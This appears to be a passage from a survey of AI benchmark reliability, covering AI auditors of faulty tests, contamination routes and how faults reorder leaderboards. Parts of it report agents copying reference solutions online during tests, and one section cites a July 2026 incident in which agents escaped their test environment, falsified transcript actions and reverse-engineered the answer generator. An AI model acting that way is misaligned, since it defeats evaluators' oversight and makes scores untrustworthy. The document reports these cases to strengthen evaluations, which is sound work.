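An engineer who attempts the task without seeing the reference solution can't mistake an arbitrary choice in it for an obvious one. The 2024 reviewers of SWE-bench Verified could, because they had read the developers' fix. But one success doesn't show that every correct solution would pass. Suppose the instruction omits a detail, and 70% of competent engineers would choose the option that the tests require. A single engineer would pass 70% of the time, so the fault would probably go unnoticed. Three engineers working independently would all pass only 0.7³ = 34% of the time. The method works best for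 details that nobody could guess, such as an unusual function name. It doesn't reveal tests with low coverage or an instruction that gives too much away, since both make passing easier.

### Requiring a failing example

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a suspected fault only if running code reproduces it. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, built much like SWE-bench. Their check for over-strict tests has four steps.

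1. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. Either can flag an assertion that might reject a correct patch.
2. Each model's agent writes a "witness", an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference in the flagged detail. If a test demands the exact wording of a warning, for example, the witness words the warning differently.
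3. The agent runs the tests on the witness. The fault counts only if the flagged assertion rejects a witness that the model considers reasonable.
4. If the two models' first ratings disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's witness, and they debate the case.

Of the 2,265 tasks that entered the audit, 1,091 (48%) had over-strict tests. Screening removed some tasks before the models judged their assertions, and the share among the 2,001 that remained was 55%. Both models upheld the verdict on 963 tasks, and only one did on the other 128. The fourth step rechecked 374 suspected tasks and cleared 171 of them.

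A failed witness proves that the tests reject a particular patch, but not that the patch is correct. However, 98.3% of the witnesses passed all the pass-to-pass tests, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no flagged assertion, so most of them worked apart from the disputed detail. A model still has to judge whether the issue or the repository settles that detail.

Two researchers checked this judgement without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions (73%) required something that was left unspecified. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be between 59% and 84%. If 73% held for all 1,091 flagged tasks, about 800 would be faulty, which is still 40% of the tasks judged.

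To look for missed faults, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 79 tasks that the models had cleared and rechecked them using witnesses and debate. Two had over-strict tests. But the same two models did the rechecking, so they would have again missed any fault that neither can recognise.

Repairing the tasks provided more independent evidence. The researchers added the missing requirement to the issue and had a small model attempt each task eight times. On 154 repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight than before. On 92 unchanged tasks, its average was the same when measured again. In one task from moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, adding one sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

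### How accurate are AI auditors?

Measuring an auditor's accuracy requires cases where the right verdict is known. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses such cases, drawn from human audits and agents' results, to evaluate a detector of over-strict tests. Two models, again Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read a task's instruction and tests, but not the repository or the reference patch. Each model scores the task from 1 to 4, and the detector flags it only if both scores are at least 3.

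In one example task, a Django form field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The only requirement in the issue is that the field not crash, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors that check reproductions of machine-learning experiments rather than benchmark items. They check whether an agent that claims to have reproduced an experiment really made the required measurement. One auditor looks for violations and a second tries to refute its findings. Two people labelled 818 results and found 39 invalid.

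| Auditor | Faulty cases found | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests, both models must agree | 100 of 112 (89%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Over-strict tests, GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 105 of 112 (94%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |
| Reproduced experiments, Codex | 31 of 39 (79%) | 4 of 779 (0.5%) |
| Reproduced experiments, Claude | 24 of 39 (62%) | 4 of 779 (0.5%) |

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks had over-strict tests, then at the rates in the table, the pair of models would find 89 of them and wrongly flag about 38 sound tasks, so 70% of its flags would be right. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would find 94 and wrongly flag about 163, so only 37% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair, so a second model isn't always needed, but builders may not know in advance which model they can trust alone.

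These rates come from clear cases. For many of the faulty tasks, all three of the 2024 reviewers had objected to the tests. All three had approved each of the sound tasks, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved it. The detector found 97% of the faulty tasks from the 2024 review but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose instructions are longer. When Aggarwal and Hu ran it on whole benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. They had no set of known sound tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

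The researchers also checked the flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. A model loosened the flagged requirements, and when the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher pass rate for flagged tests supports the flags, although the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

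An auditor can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, which doesn't help anyone repair it. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests auditors on faults that benchmark builders had acknowledged in later updates. An auditor based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of them when it had to name the right cause. Counting every flag on a faulty task as a success overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points.

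Results on Terminal-Bench 2 were only a little better. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared its auditor's findings with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently set out to fix. The auditor found 14 of them (67%). It reported 24 faults in those tasks, so 58% of its reports matched the maintainers' list. More of the reports may be correct, because that list was incomplete.

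The choice of known faults can also make an auditor look better than it is. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tests an auditor on 12 faults in a scientific programming benchmark. The benchmark's authors confirmed all 12, but the faults were first found during auditing, so the test leaves out any that auditing didn't find.

### Why planted faults are easier to find

Researchers often plant faults to test an auditor, because they then know what it should find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted faults with real ones in code that describes computer chips. The real faults were mistakes that language models had made when writing the code. The planted ones were made by a program that changed a single operation in a correct design. Twelve models reviewed both kinds of fault in the same 42 designs, giving 504 verdicts on each kind. They missed the real fault in 28 verdicts (5.6%)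 but the planted fault in only nine (1.8%).

Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible symbol, while a model's mistake is part of code written to look right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, reports a much larger gap and gives similar reasons for it. The F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs were typically about five lines long, followed familiar patterns and occurred one at a time, none of which is true of real bugs.

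The faults left in a finished benchmark are those that earlier checks missed. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) studied a similar set of faults, using 110 model-written solutions to short Python problems that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Terra found 10.7% of these in one reading. When a flag in any of eight readings counted, it found 30.0%, but it also flagged 16.0% of the correct solutions.

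The same auditor did better on planted faults. It flagged 23 of 25 scientific reports in which Dong had written the same wrong result into every file, and 65 of 140 damaged data tables. These are different tasks, so planting alone doesn't explain the gap. Mahmud's comparison is better evidence of the effect of planting because it uses the same designs.

A planted fault also has a definite right answer, because the researcher started from something correct, while real faults often lack one. The first three families of auditors failed to flag 57 of Dong's 110 faulty solutions in any reading. Two models later judged that, for 44 of the 57, the problem text did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests required. Some of these "missed bugs" may therefore be correct solutions that over-strict tests rejected.

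The same difficulty affects audits of benchmark items. A wrong value planted in a test contradicts the instruction or the reference solution, so an auditor can find it by comparing them. An auditor can't find a missing requirement this way because it creates no such contradiction.

Some apparent auditor errors are errors in the labels. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly sound reports, and eight of those flags identified real mistakes in how the reports had been built. Mahmud removed six designs whose "faulty" versions worked correctly, and these had accounted for half of the faults that the models seemed to miss. Researchers therefore need to read disputed cases before counting them as auditor errors.

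### Cost, repetition and shared blind spots

Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on models, not counting some of the agents' work. By one estimate, the human review for SWE-bench Verified took about 80 minutes per task. The low cost of AI auditors makes very broad audits possible. The auditor that Wang and colleagues tried on Terminal-Bench 2 also examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of them, with rates from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. People have checked only a small part of these reports, so the reports are more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating fault rates.

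AI auditors can also find faults that careful human review missed. The builders of Terminal-Bench 2 spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task's test coverage, and it gave 15 tasks low ratings. The blogger reviewed these manually, found two false alarms, and lacked the expertise to judge three others. In one task, the reference solution broke the instructions by accepting some internet addresses with leading zeros, and no test included such an address.

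Builders can repeat an audit after every repair or whenever a better model appears, though the results vary a little between runs. When Aggarwal and Hu ran the same detector twice on 138 tasks, six flags changed.

Repeating an audit corrects only random errors. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each design. The five verdicts were unanimous on 93% to 94% of the designs, and taking the majority didn't improve accuracy. Dong's eight readings found more faults because a flag in any one of them counted, but that rule also adds false alarms. Combining 20 readings from three model families raised the share of faults found to 48.2%, but also raised the share of correct solutions flagged to 36.0%.

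False alarms can be systematic too. The twelve models in Mahmud's study rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, often because they misapplied a rule of the language or invented a requirement. An auditor that invents requirements would wrongly flag tests as over-strict or low-coverage.

Models also differ in whether they attribute failures to the task or the solver. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker models too often attribute an agent's failure to the task. Its best auditor, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake when it could run the benchmark's grading software, attributing failures to its own code when the benchmark had caused them. Gemini mostly did not make this mistake.

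*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* argues that missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm, because people can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the evidence. This is reasonable if people do look, but checking takes time. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair, the 45 tasks with rejected flags would have taken about 90 of the 404 hours at the average time per task. A pipeline that automatically discards every flagged item avoids that work but loses sound items. The lost items may well be the more complex ones, since the longer designs had the most false alarms in Mahmud's study.

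## Does generating new items prevent contamination?

An item with no construction faults can still give a misleading score if the model gets the answer without solving the problem. Many builders generate new items to prevent this, since a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. But a new question can come from an old source or follow a familiar pattern, and an agent with internet access could look up the answer during the test.

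### Why the earlier checks don't detect contamination

Compiling an item, running its reference solution and having experts review it can't detect contamination, because these checks examine the item and not the model. If a company adds an item to its training data, the code still builds, the reference solution still passes, and experts still find the instruction fair. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed expert review, yet OpenAI later got models to recite the reference fixes for some of them. Having an engineer solve a task blind shows that the task can be solved from its text, but not that a given model solved it that way.

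Some checks may cause contamination, because difficulty filters and AI auditors often send items, sometimes with the reference solutions, to models run by outside companies. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. Whether those samples end up in training data depends on each company's policies.

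### Five routes to an answer

Angulo and colleagues identify five ways information about an answer can reach a model. Four involve training, and the fifth occurs during the test.

| Route | Example | Does a new item close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | The training data contain the question and its answer | Yes, if the item really is new |
| Its source material | The question is new, but the training data contain the medical case report behind it | No, if the source is public |
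| A later-known outcome | The task is to predict which gene causes a disease, and the training data report the discovery | Only if nobody knew the outcome when training ended |
| The general pattern | A new word problem follows a template the model has practised | No, if it comes from the same template |
| The test itself | An agent finds the answer online or in files left in its environment | No |

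Angulo and colleagues separate the first two routes by asking whether keeping the item secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have kept translated or reworded copies of the item out of the training data, so such copies count as the item itself. It would not have kept out the article from which someone wrote the item.

They conclude that keeping a test set private only prevents models from training on the items themselves. Generating new items does a little more, because builders can write them about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. Both protections can expire, because the next model may train on an item once the builders publish it, or on an outcome once it is known.

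### When a new item isn't new

A generator can produce the same puzzle from two different seeds. Suppose it has 50,000 distinct items, all equally likely, and 20,000 random draws entered a model's training data. The chance that a particular item is missing from the training data is

(1 − 1/50,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−0.4) = 67%.

About 33% of "new" test items have therefore already appeared in training. If the model solves 60% of unseen items and 95% of seen ones, its score will be

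0.33 × 95% + 0.67 × 60% = 71.6%,

which is almost 12 points too high.

| Distinct items | Share of test items seen after 20,000 draws |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 33% |
| 500,000 | 4% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.4% |

Builders can't infer the number of distinct items from the number of possible seeds, so they should count the distinct puzzles directly. Uneven sampling can increase the overlap. If half of all draws came from 5,000 of the 50,000 items, the share already seen would rise from 33% to 53%.

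*TuringSpace* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles on web pages, has three safeguards against overlap between training and test puzzles. Its builders reserve the test seeds, use different objects and images for training and testing, and reject any training puzzle whose spatial layout matches a test puzzle's. The last step catches duplicates that different seeds produce, but the builders can't use it to remove matching puzzles from training data they don't control, such as another company's.

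### What each kind of generation inherits

Items mined from public code are the most exposed. The issue, the fix and the tests may all be online, along with release notes and later versions of the program. Rewording the instruction doesn't remove any of that. Items based on very recent changes are safer for models whose training ended before those changes were made. Private code, such as the repository Meta uses for its benchmark, avoids public exposure, although the company that owns the code can still train on it.

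Items written by a language model often reuse existing ideas, even when the text is new. AutoCodeBench's problems start from snippets in public GitHub repositories, so a model being tested may have trained on the original code. A model that writes problems without snippets still draws on its own training data, which may overlap heavily with that of the models being tested.

A puzzle generator usually has no source document or later outcome that could leak. The main risk is that a model learns the pattern, because every item follows the same rules.

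### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI tested whether models remember SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, reference patch and tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers.

After each turn, a judging model rated how much the answer revealed about the task. When this model found strong evidence of contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

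OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the reference fix or the exact task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that one fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the task text and the fix when given only a task's identifier.

The evidence from GPT-5.2 is a little weaker. Its prompt hinted that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model answered with a line of code that stops the function if either the username or the password is missing. The hint nearly gives away the username check, but it doesn't mention the password.

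OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so its probe can't show how much memorization raised scores. The probe can also miss contamination, since a model may fail to reproduce a fix when prompted but still benefit from having been trained on it. OpenAI's probe of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

OpenAI recommends password-protecting published datasets and excluding files that contain canary strings, which are unique markers that identify benchmark data. It also recommends paying experts to write original tasks in private. These steps can protect new items but can't reverse contamination in a model that has already been trained on old ones.

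### Practising on a generator

ArgGYM generates puzzles about conflicting arguments and has a frozen set of 1,440 items for comparing models. Deveci and colleagues used its generators to make fresh items for training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and rewarded the model when the verifier passed its answer. None of the training seeds matched a test seed. They then tested the model on the frozen set and on a separate held-out set of 1,440 items.

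| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen set | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| Held-out set | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Held-out items from levels above those in training | 6.2% | 38.4% |
| BoardgameQA (reasoning with conflicting rules) | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Belief-R (revising conclusions) | 49.9% | 49.6% |

After training, the small model scored higher on the frozen set than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (45.0%), although it had not trained on any of the set's items. It improved even on combinations of task and level that it had not seen in training, so it did more than memorize answers.

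But the improvement was mostly specific to ArgGYM. On 13 outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from −0.8 to +5.4 points. The largest gain, on the science test GPQA Diamond, came partly because the model ran out of space less often. On questions that both versions of the model finished answering, the gain was 1.9 points. BoardgameQA had little room for improvement, but Belief-R had plenty and didn't improve.

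Whether this training counts as contamination depends on what people use the score to show. Deveci and colleagues designed ArgGYM for training as well as testing, so for them the higher score is a success. But most of the increase would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of better reasoning about conflicting information in general.

A common test for contamination compares a model's scores on old and new items, because a model that had memorised the old items should do worse on the new ones. Here the frozen and held-out scores differ by only 0.6 points, because practice on the generator helps equally with both sets, so the comparison does not reveal it. Angulo and colleagues recommend regenerating items from a published generator to control for familiar patterns. That works if the model has practised on a few fixed examples, but not if it has practised on the generator itself.

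Changing the rules between training and testing is a stronger remedy. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games where players draw paths on grids, has 22 public games for training and 17 private games for testing. The test games use rules that don't appear in training. Each begins with five small levels that introduce its rules, so the model has to work them out during the test. Knowing the grids and controls may still help, but a solution learned for one game's rules won't work for another's.

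### Soft contamination

Developers can also train a model on a pattern without intending to. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied soft contamination, which is training on semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate looks different from the test item but teaches a model how to solve it. For example, a test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written function that does the same thing.

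The researchers searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software turned each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. For each test item, the researchers looked among the closest 0.1% of matches in each of five datasets, and language models judged 100 matches per dataset.

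The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters caught few of these duplicates because most detect matching strings of text. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

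The CodeForces figure could be too high, although Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds. Each problem had about 500 candidate matches, and a single false match was enough to count the problem as duplicated. If the judges wrongly accepted just 0.2% of candidates, with errors independent across candidates, 63% of the problems with no real duplicate would still appear to have one. A safer minimum is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more secure because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates.

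### Does soft contamination raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how training on semantic duplicates of benchmark items affects scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark as a control.

| Benchmark | Before training | Half with duplicates | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
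|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids, reworded) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the held-out items as on those with duplicates in its training data. Training on texts that were similar but not duplicates made little difference. Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow generalisation because it extended to the rest of the benchmark but not to the related one. However, the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so that test could easily have missed a modest improvement in general ability.

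The other two benchmarks don't fit this pattern. The MBPP training helped even more on the related benchmark, which suggests the model became better at short Python programs in general. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit, and more heavily altered ones lowered the score on both halves by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's test items, which makes the ZebraLogic results harder to interpret.

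A second experiment used fewer duplicates. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given test item. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 MuSR items than they did after training without the duplicates.

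The researchers describe this dose as realistic, but it is probably too high for MuSR. MBPP's exercises are simple and common, whereas they found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's later training data or in the sample of its earlier data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the 11.4-point gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models' results don't have this weakness, since clean training improved their scores. The experiment is good evidence that soft contamination can raise scores on unseen items, but the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

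### Looking up answers during a test

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. This can happen even if the items are newer than the model. The information may come from a website, or from a file or project history that the builders left in the test environment.

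Dan and colleagues report that a leading model copied reference solutions from a code-hosting site on 351 of the tasks it solved in the first version of SWE-Bench Pro. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of them, though it may have remembered some of those answers from training. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so copying may have raised the score by about 16 points. The model may have failed some of the 114 on the second attempt by chance.

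A similar comparison suggests that chance explains little of the drop. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of the same benchmark that also blocked leaks of this kind. In that test, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

The effect can be much smaller when the model already knows most of the answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web on six sets of medical questions. They recorded three levels of leakage:

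- The search results point to pages about the benchmark, such as a site that hosts the dataset.
- A page contains the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- A page contains both the question and the answer.

The agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. Across the six benchmarks, leakage raised scores by up to 4%. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing questions that had leaks with questions that didn't, which assumes that both groups were equally difficult. Questions that many websites discuss may well be easier.

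### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Keeping the item out of training data | Public sources, familiar patterns and leaks during testing |
| Fresh seeds | Avoiding repeated items | Practice on the generator |
| Altered versions | Detecting memorised wording | Practised patterns |
| Network isolation | Stopping web searches | Memory from training and files in the environment |
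| Transcript review | Detecting searches and copying | Memory that leaves no trace in the transcript |

Private items lose some of their protection once someone tests a commercial model on them, because the company's servers receive the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) therefore distinguishes a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, which has gone to commercial services, from a private set of 120 for final competition scoring. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, requires companies to agree not to keep the test data and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles, which can reveal overfitting to the public ones.

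Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items, so faults in how they were built may last longer. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, and add that constantly replacing items makes scores from different years hard to compare. They propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers that a language model computes after reading it. Another model could continue from a translated version of those numbers, but developers couldn't easily recover the text for training. The system isn't finished, and it would need access to a model's internals, so the company behind a closed model would have to run the test itself.

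Altered versions of test items work well against pure memorisation. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

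Those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without memorising them. Spiesberger and colleagues' models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and improved on held-out items, so an altered version wouldn't necessarily have exposed their training. A large drop on altered items is therefore good evidence of memorisation, provided the changes didn't make the items harder, but a model that has practised the pattern may still show only a small drop.

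Network isolation is the most direct defence against agents looking up answers. Dan and colleagues now let the agent contact only the model it runs on. When they left the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs (5%) contacted code-hosting sites. They acknowledge that blocking these sites does not stop the model from using solutions it learned in training.

Transcript review can show whether isolation worked, but CAISI warns that reading every transcript takes too long and that spot checks can miss rare cases. If 5% of runs involve a lookup, a reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has a 36% chance of seeing none. CAISI recommends using AI tools to search the full set.

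Transcripts may also be unreliable if an agent can alter them. Angulo and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which agents escaped their test environment. The investigators estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately falsified actions. Evaluators therefore also need records from outside the environment, such as network logs.

In the same incident, agents worked out how the benchmark produced its answers, and the published generator code contained enough information to do so. Publishing a generator lets other researchers make new items and check for bugs, but it may also help agents calculate answers without doing the task. Builders can reduce this risk by keeping secret some of the information needed to calculate the answers in the scored set.

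### Reporting what remains unknown

Since no single remedy closes all five routes, Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

- **Groups:** scores for different parts of the test, such as rare and common diseases.
- **Effort:** the software around the model, its budget and the number of attempts.
- **Contamination:** the status of each route, as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
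- **Regeneration:** whether other people can generate new items.

They attach the form to a score rather than to a benchmark because one evaluator may block the network while another leaves it open. Anyone who enters "unknown" should specify whether the information can't be verified, hasn't been checked, or is being withheld.

One of their examples is a test about the genetic causes of disease. They mark the item route as controlled because the builders haven't published the scored items with their answers. The source route is not controlled because the questions come from published case reports, and the outcome route is unknown because outsiders can't verify when a model's training data end. The route through the test itself is also unknown under the form's rules, because the evaluators turned the network off and reviewed the transcripts but had no independent evidence that the isolation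 held.

To test whether people could apply the categories consistently, two outside coders rated how fully AI companies' model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations covered the five routes and the form's other three fields. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa between the coders ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight ratings, with a median of 0.21. When one coder rated five documents again, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

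The two kappas of zero, for source material and general patterns, overstate the disagreement. The coders agreed on 79% of the documents, but nearly all the documents lacked this information, and kappa can be low when almost every rating is the same. The disagreement about answers found during a test is more serious. The coders agreed on only 55% of the documents, and many of their disputes were about whether the model could access outside information. Angulo and colleagues have since written a more explicit rule for this, but haven't tested it.

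After an author settled the disagreements, at most 8% of the documents gave full information about any one route, and none covered all five. Only one document described its controls against models finding answers during the test.

Filling in the form should be easier than coding someone else's document, since evaluators know how they ran their own test. But readers can't verify most of the entries. For commercial models, usually only the developer can check whether the training data contain an item, its source or a later outcome. Independent evaluators can still test altered items and review their own transcripts, so they have less reason to mark the other two routes "unknown".

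## How far do the remaining faults move scores and rankings?

Audits put the share of faulty tasks at about 30% in SWE-Bench Pro and at least 16% in SWE-bench Verified. The effect on a model's score depends on whether the faulty tasks are too strict or too lenient, and whether the model passes them anyway.

### A model of the observed score

Divide a benchmark's items into valid items, over-strict items and under-tested items, meaning those whose low-coverage tests accept some wrong answers. If these groups make up shares v, s and u of the benchmark, and a model passes shares pᵥ, pₛ and pᵤ of them, its observed score is

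score = v·pᵥ + s·pₛ + u·pᵤ, where v + s + u = 1.

pᵥ is the only one of the three pass rates that fairly measures the model's ability. In the following invented example, model A is better at the valid items, but model B has memorized some of the unstated details that the over-strict tests require.

| Items | Share of benchmark | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 70% | 80% | 75% |
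| Over-strict | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Under-tested | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Observed score | | 67.5% | 72.0% |

The weaker model, B, ranks first. A gains 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points over B on the valid items but loses 0.20 × 40 = 8 points on the over-strict ones. If under-tested items stay at 10%, B scores higher whenever over-strict items make up more than 10% of the benchmark.

Over-strict items also put an artificial ceiling on scores. A model that passed every valid and under-tested item, but did no better than A on the over-strict ones, would score 70 + 2 + 10 = 82%. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that nearly a fifth of the tasks were too hard for the model.

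A larger sample doesn't remove this error, because new items from the same pipeline will contain about the same share of faults. If we treat each result as an independent draw, B wrongly ranks first about 76% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 500, and almost always with 5,000. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this error either, because it covers only the random variation in which items the builders sampled.

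Results on SWE-bench Verified resemble the example. Aggarwal and Hu, whose detector flagged 23% of its tasks as over-strict, found that the top 30 submissions on the public leaderboard passed an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks therefore account for nearly two-thirds of these submissions' failures. They are also harder on average, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the pass rates were still 41% and 93% among tasks that reviewers thought would take under 15 minutes.

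### When memory supplies the missing detail

Prior exposure should help most on over-strict items, because skill can't reveal a function name that the developers chose arbitrarily. If a model solves 80% of the valid items and 10% of the over-strict ones without prior exposure, remembering answers can add at most 20 points on the valid items but up to 90 on the over-strict ones.

OpenAI found evidence of this in SWE-bench Verified. It reports that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, because they have the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the Django task whose `edit_only` parameter it recalled. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. But OpenAI published the model's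 reasoning for only one of the 31, and the model may have guessed or inferred the missing details in some of the others.

A model that repeats a wrong reference answer gives clearer evidence of exposure, since it is unlikely to reach that answer by good reasoning. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, point out that one problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15, when it is 8. When they asked ChatGPT about the problem in 2023, it answered 15.

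*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for the same pattern statistically in tests of reward models, which score other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels the audit identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have seen the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that benchmark.

### Opposite repairs to the same benchmark

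Two groups changed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded its leading submissions. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. Aggarwal and Hu instead loosened the flagged tests. If every failed patch that then passed counted as a success, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 points.

One submission, the coding agent TRAE running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, originally scored 78.8% and ranked first. It scored 62.2% and fell to fifth with the stronger tests, but scored 87.8% and ranked first with the looser ones.

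Neither figure is its true score. Some of the stronger tests may still reject correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu call their gains an upper bound, because a loosened test can pass a patch that is wrong in the part it no longer checks. A fair score would require both strengthening the weak tests and loosening the overly strict ones.

Nearly every submission changed rank in both studies, all 30 with the stronger tests and 28 of 30 with the looser ones. But neighbouring submissions had nearly equal scores to begin with. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbours in the top 30 using a paired test, which considers only the tasks that exactly one of the two submissions passed. The typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one, as when one submission alone passes 31 tasks and the other alone passes 30. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs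 differed by more than chance could explain, so almost any regrading would have reshuffled them.

Large changes in rank are more informative. With the looser tests, a submission using GPT-5.2 gained 60 tasks, more than any other, and rose from 23rd to 14th. OpenAI had caught GPT-5.2 recalling an unstated detail, but the model's memory evidently didn't supply most of the details it needed.

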